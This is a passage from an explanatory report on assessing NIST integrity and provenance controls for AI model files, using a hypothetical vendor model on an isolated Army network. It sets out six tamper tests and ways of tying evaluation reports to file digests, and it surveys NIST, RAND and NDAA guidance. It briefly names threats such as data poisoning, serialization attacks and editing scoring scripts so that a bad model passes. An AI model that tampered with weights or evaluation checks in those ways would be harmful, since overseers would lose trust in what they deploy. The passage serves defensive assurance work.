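An authorizing official who accepts an open risk of this kind needs to know which files the system will run and whether the planned checks work. Assessors find this out at the Assess step of the Risk Management Framework, using procedures from SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2022). NIST issued it as a companion to the control catalog and updated it in November 2023. According to NIST, assessors use the procedures to verify that an organization has implemented its controls and that the controls achieve their stated objectives.

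### Examine, interview and test

Each procedure breaks a control into short statements that an assessor can find true or false. The study notes *800-53a*, which repeat NIST's text, list three methods for doing so:

- *Examine* means reviewing documents and records, such as the security plan or a tool's logs.
- *Interview* means questioning the people who do the work.
- *Test* means operating a mechanism or process and comparing what happens with what should happen.

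The assessment procedure splits SI-7's two blanks into six, as ATO Pathways' *SI-7* shows. The owner must define the software, the firmware and the information to check, and the actions to take for each. An owner who put "the model's release directory" on a single combined list must therefore say whether it counts as software or information. Putting the whole directory on both lists is the easiest way to make sure no file is left out.

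The assessor then checks whether the tools and actions work for each kind of file. *SI - System and Information Integrity*, an unofficial online copy of the procedures, lists what to examine, whom to interview, and what to test. For SI-7, the documents to examine include the security plan, the tools' configuration settings, and the tools' records of unauthorized changes. The people to interview include system administrators and whoever is responsible for integrity. The only item to test is the integrity tool. The enhancements add others, such as the notification mechanism for SI-7(2) and the automatic response for SI-7(5).

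A new system may have no records of an unauthorized change because none has happened. Deliberately altering a file produces those records and shows whether the integrity-checking tool works. But assessors do not have to use every method on every item, and a team short of time could read the plan, interview an administrator and never run the tool. The program should ask for a live test when it agrees on the assessment plan.

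SR-4 requires the organization to document, monitor and maintain provenance. An assessor can check separately that a record exists, that somebody is watching it for unauthorized changes, and that it describes the files in use today. The control's discussion also advises organizations to have procedures for transferring provenance records, and responsibility for them, to another organization, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. For a purchased model, an assessor can ask who took over the records when the vendor delivered it.

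The catalog's examples of evidence for SR-4(4) come from ordinary IT and include software identification tags, component inventories and firmware hashes tied to the hardware, according to myctrl.tools. A model's closest equivalents are its signed manifest and a bill of materials that lists its datasets and parent models. The site's suggested interview questions include who is responsible for managing supply chain risks. A program could answer that without knowing anything about its model, but would find it harder to answer "How do you know what this model was trained on?" from a policy document.

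### A vendor model on an isolated military network

Suppose an Army aviation unit wants a language model to answer mechanics' questions about helicopter repair, on a classified network with no outside connection. A vendor has fine-tuned an openly released model on a snapshot of repair records, and it signs both the model and the snapshot with OMS. The unit plans to train a new adapter from the snapshot every quarter, so the snapshot has to go onto the network too. The program rates the system high for integrity and has added SR-4 to its plan. It brings in each release as follows:

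1. On an unclassified computer, an administrator verifies the vendor's two signatures against the signer named in the contract.
2. A release manager lists every file with its SHA-384 digest. The list covers the model, the snapshot and the program's own prompt template, which the vendor never signed.
3. A test team evaluates the listed files and signs the results.
4. The release manager signs the list with a tool approved for classified systems.
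5. A courier carries everything across on a disk and records the handover.
6. On the classified network, a loading program checks the list's signature and the files' digests whenever the serving software loads the model or a training job opens the snapshot.

The table gives examples of evidence an assessor could collect.

| Control | Examine | Interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7 | The lists of protected files in the security plan; the loading program's logs | The administrator who would respond to a mismatch | Alter a file and try to load the model |
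| SI-7(1) | Records showing a check at every load | The developer of the loading program | Load a model without restarting the server |
| SI-7(7) | Incident tickets for earlier mismatches | The incident response team | Follow one alert until it becomes a ticket |
| SI-7(15) | The contract clause that names the vendor's signer | The administrator who verifies deliveries | Present a release signed by someone else |
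| SR-4 | Provenance statements; the custody log | Whoever receives records from the vendor | Trace one file on the server back to its source |

For the SR-4 trace, the assessor picks a weight shard on the classified server and computes its SHA-384 and SHA-256 digests. The SHA-384 digest should appear in the release manager's list, and the SHA-256 digest in the vendor's manifest. The vendor's provenance statement should list the manifest's root digest as its output and the snapshot's digest as an input. Finally, the assessor recomputes the snapshot's digest from the files on the network.

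If every value matches, the records are consistent back to the vendor's fine-tuning. They will probably stop there, because the publisher of the original open model may never have released its training data. The assessor should report where the records end, even if the program's SR-4 entry doesn't require earlier ones.

### Six tests and their expected results

The assessor should run the tests on a separate server with the same loading program, settings and trusted keys as the live one, and first confirm that an unaltered copy loads. Otherwise, a server that lacks the key it needs would appear to pass all six tests because it rejects everything.

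| Change | Expected result | Likely fault if the change goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one byte near the end of the last weight shard | The digest does not match, and the model does not load | The tool checks the signature on the list but does not hash the files, or hashes only part of each file |
| Delete the signature on the list | The model does not load | The loading program fails open |
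| Restore last quarter's files with last quarter's signed list | The signature is valid, but the model does not load because the list is not the current one | The program accepts anything the release manager has ever signed |
| Have someone with a valid military certificate, but no authority to approve releases, sign the current list | The model does not load, and the log names the wrong signer | The program checks who issued the certificate but not who holds it |
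| Edit the prompt template | The vendor's signature still verifies, but the model does not load because the template's digest does not match the list | No check covers the template |
| Replace one snapshot shard with the same shard from an older snapshot | The training job stops before it reads any records | The snapshot is not on the SI-7 list, or the job checks only file names |

Each test should change only one thing. In the fourth test, for example, the files and the list must stay unchanged. If the tester also alters a weight file, the digest check will stop the model and hide a missing check of the signer's name. A certificate the tester generated would not work either, because the program would reject it as coming from an unknown authority. If the vendor signs with a certificate, the assessor should repeat this test on the unclassified computer, since the documented OMS command takes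 a root certificate but no signer's name. The repeat test requires a second certificate under the same root, which the vendor may have to supply.

Flipping one byte changes a single weight among billions, so the model would almost certainly answer questions as before. Flipping a byte near the end of the file also shows whether a tool reads only the file's header.

To pass the restored-version test, the loading program can pin the current list's digest in a configuration file that the storage administrators cannot edit.

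In the template test, unlike the others, the vendor's signature is supposed to verify, so an assessor should not count "verification succeeded" in the log as a failure. The program's own list has to block the change, and the test will show whether the release manager left the template off that list.

For the dataset test, an older shard is better than a corrupted one. A training program may crash on a corrupted file, and the crash can look like a successful check. An older shard has the right format, so the program would train an adapter on it without errors, perhaps using repair instructions that the Army has since withdrawn.

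Blocking the model is only part of what the high-impact controls require. After each test, the assessor should also check that:

- an alert reached the people named under SI-7(2), who must be able to receive it on the isolated network
- the automatic response under SI-7(5) restored the approved files
- the incident team opened a ticket and kept the altered file
- the log gives the file's path and both digests, or the signer's name if the signer was the problem

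The assessor should also try asking the model a question, because a faulty tool can report the wrong result, as the first stable OMS library did.

These results cover only one configuration on one day. A later update to the serving software could bypass the loading program without anyone noticing. SI-6, Security and Privacy Function Verification, is in the high baseline and requires organizations to verify that the security functions they list are working, with an alert when a verification fails. The organization chooses when to verify, such as at system startup or on a regular schedule. If it lists the model check under SI-6, it can repeat the byte-flip test automatically every week on a small dummy model.

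### Tying test results to the exact files

The authorizing official also reads the test team's report on how well the model answers questions. Suppose the team found that version 3 answered 91 percent of 500 repair questions correctly. The team tested the 16-bit weights in a laboratory, but the classified server has less GPU memory, so a contractor installed a 4-bit copy. Because everyone calls both copies "version 3", the official could approve the 4-bit copy without knowing that nobody had tested it, even if each person did their job properly.

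A digest in the report would expose the mistake. In the Army example, the report should give the SHA-384 digest of the release manager's list, because the list covers the names and contents of all the files. Four values then have to agree:

- the digest in the signed test report
- the digest of the list that the release manager signed
- the digest that the loading program recorded when it last loaded the model
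- the digest that the assessor computes from the list on the classified server, after checking the files against it

If the contractor had swapped in the 4-bit copy, its files would not match the list. Even if the contractor had persuaded the release manager to sign a new list for that copy, the new list's digest would not match the one in the test report.

A model's answers depend on the software around it as well as on its files, so a digest of the files is not enough. In the outline of its overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) warns under CM-4 (Impact Analyses) that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior". Under CM-2 (Baseline Configuration), it asks organizations to consider including machine learning libraries, data pipelines and model configuration in the baseline. A useful report would also identify the container image, the generation settings, the type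 of GPU and the test questions, with a digest for each file. Since the same weights can give different answers on different hardware, the official may also want a shorter test on the classified server.

The evaluation software needs protection too, because someone who can edit the scoring script can make a bad model pass without touching its weights. The test team should sign its report with its own key, so that the people who built or chose the model can't write their own scores.

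Under SA-15(1) in the outline, organizations are not expected to deploy models that fail their chosen quality metrics. A digest makes this rule enforceable because the loading program can require a signed report showing a passing score for the list it is about to use. When the unit trains its next adapter, the list changes, the old report no longer applies, and the new adapter cannot load until somebody tests it.

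This approach requires more testing, since even correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt template produces a new digest. A full evaluation after every small edit would be excessive, and people would look for ways around it. The program can use the impact analysis under CM-4 to decide how much to repeat, perhaps 20 questions for a spelling correction and all 500 for a new adapter. In either case, the test team signs a report for the new digest listing the tests it ran.

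### What official guidance covers so far

No NIST overlay yet explains how to apply SI-7 or SR-4 to model files. NIST's overlay project, now called COSIS, originally aimed to release its first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January 2026 outline, NIST moved the target to April through June 2026. In early December 2026, that outline was still the newest text on the project page.

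The outline works through about ten controls as examples and only names others that NIST may include, among them SI-7, SI-7(5), SR-4 and SR-11. The planned format for each control has room for recommended parameter values, so a finished overlay could suggest values for SI-7's blanks. Including SR-4 would matter most, because it is not in any baseline. The candidates do not include SI-7(6), SI-7(15) or CM-14, the controls that deal most directly with cryptographic checks and signatures, but NIST says the list is incomplete. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

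Developers have somewhat more guidance. SP 800-218A, published in 2024, extends NIST's secure software development practices to generative AI. It recommends protecting weights and training data from unauthorized changes, tracking the data's origin when known, and analyzing the data for signs of poisoning before use. SI-7 does not require this analysis. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says that a mapping between these practices and the SP 800-53 controls could help developers, but that producing one depends on resources.

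NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), calls for organizations to verify the provenance and integrity of training and input data as rigorously as they do for software and hardware, according to National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026). The profile does not supply assessment procedures for SP 800-53.

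*Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), from the research organization RAND, proposes 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53 to protect weights against organized cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND expects organizations to be able to implement them in stages over 6 to 12 months. The security levels come from earlier work on preventing the theft of weights. Theft and tampering call for partly different controls, so a program that adopts the set should check that the controls cover all six tests above. The proposal has no official force.

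#### Defense requirements

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Defense Department to produce several documents on AI security. The June 2026 dates in the table are 180 days after enactment.

| Requirement | Section | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity | 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on current practices and gaps | 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
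| Update to Congress on the AI security framework | 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| The AI security framework itself | 1513 | No date |

Section 1512 requires the policy to address model tampering, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", which hide malicious code in a saved model file. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect their integrity, according to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The Army program's security officer should ask for the current policy before writing the assessment plan, because the section does not require the department to publish it.

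Section 1513 will affect vendors more. It calls for a framework that covers data poisoning, counterfeit parts and tampering, and draws on NIST's SP 800 series as far as feasible. The department must then change its procurement rules, or take similar action, to make AI contractors follow the framework. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers weights, development data and the software used to evaluate a system's trustworthiness, so contractors would have to protect test software such as the scoring script. The strictest requirements, which apply to the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems. But the section requires the department to weigh security benefits against the drawback of slowing AI development, so the final rules could be less strict than the list of threats suggests.

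A separate provision gives the department until June 2027 to complete a framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). That framework would be a good place to require a digest in every test report. For the fiscal 2027 act, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Faster deployment would leave less time for manual checks, which is a good reason to automate how digests are compared.

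Neither section 1512 nor section 1513 mentions digital signatures. A program that wants a signed model, a signed dataset and test results tied to their digests still has to ask for them in its contract.
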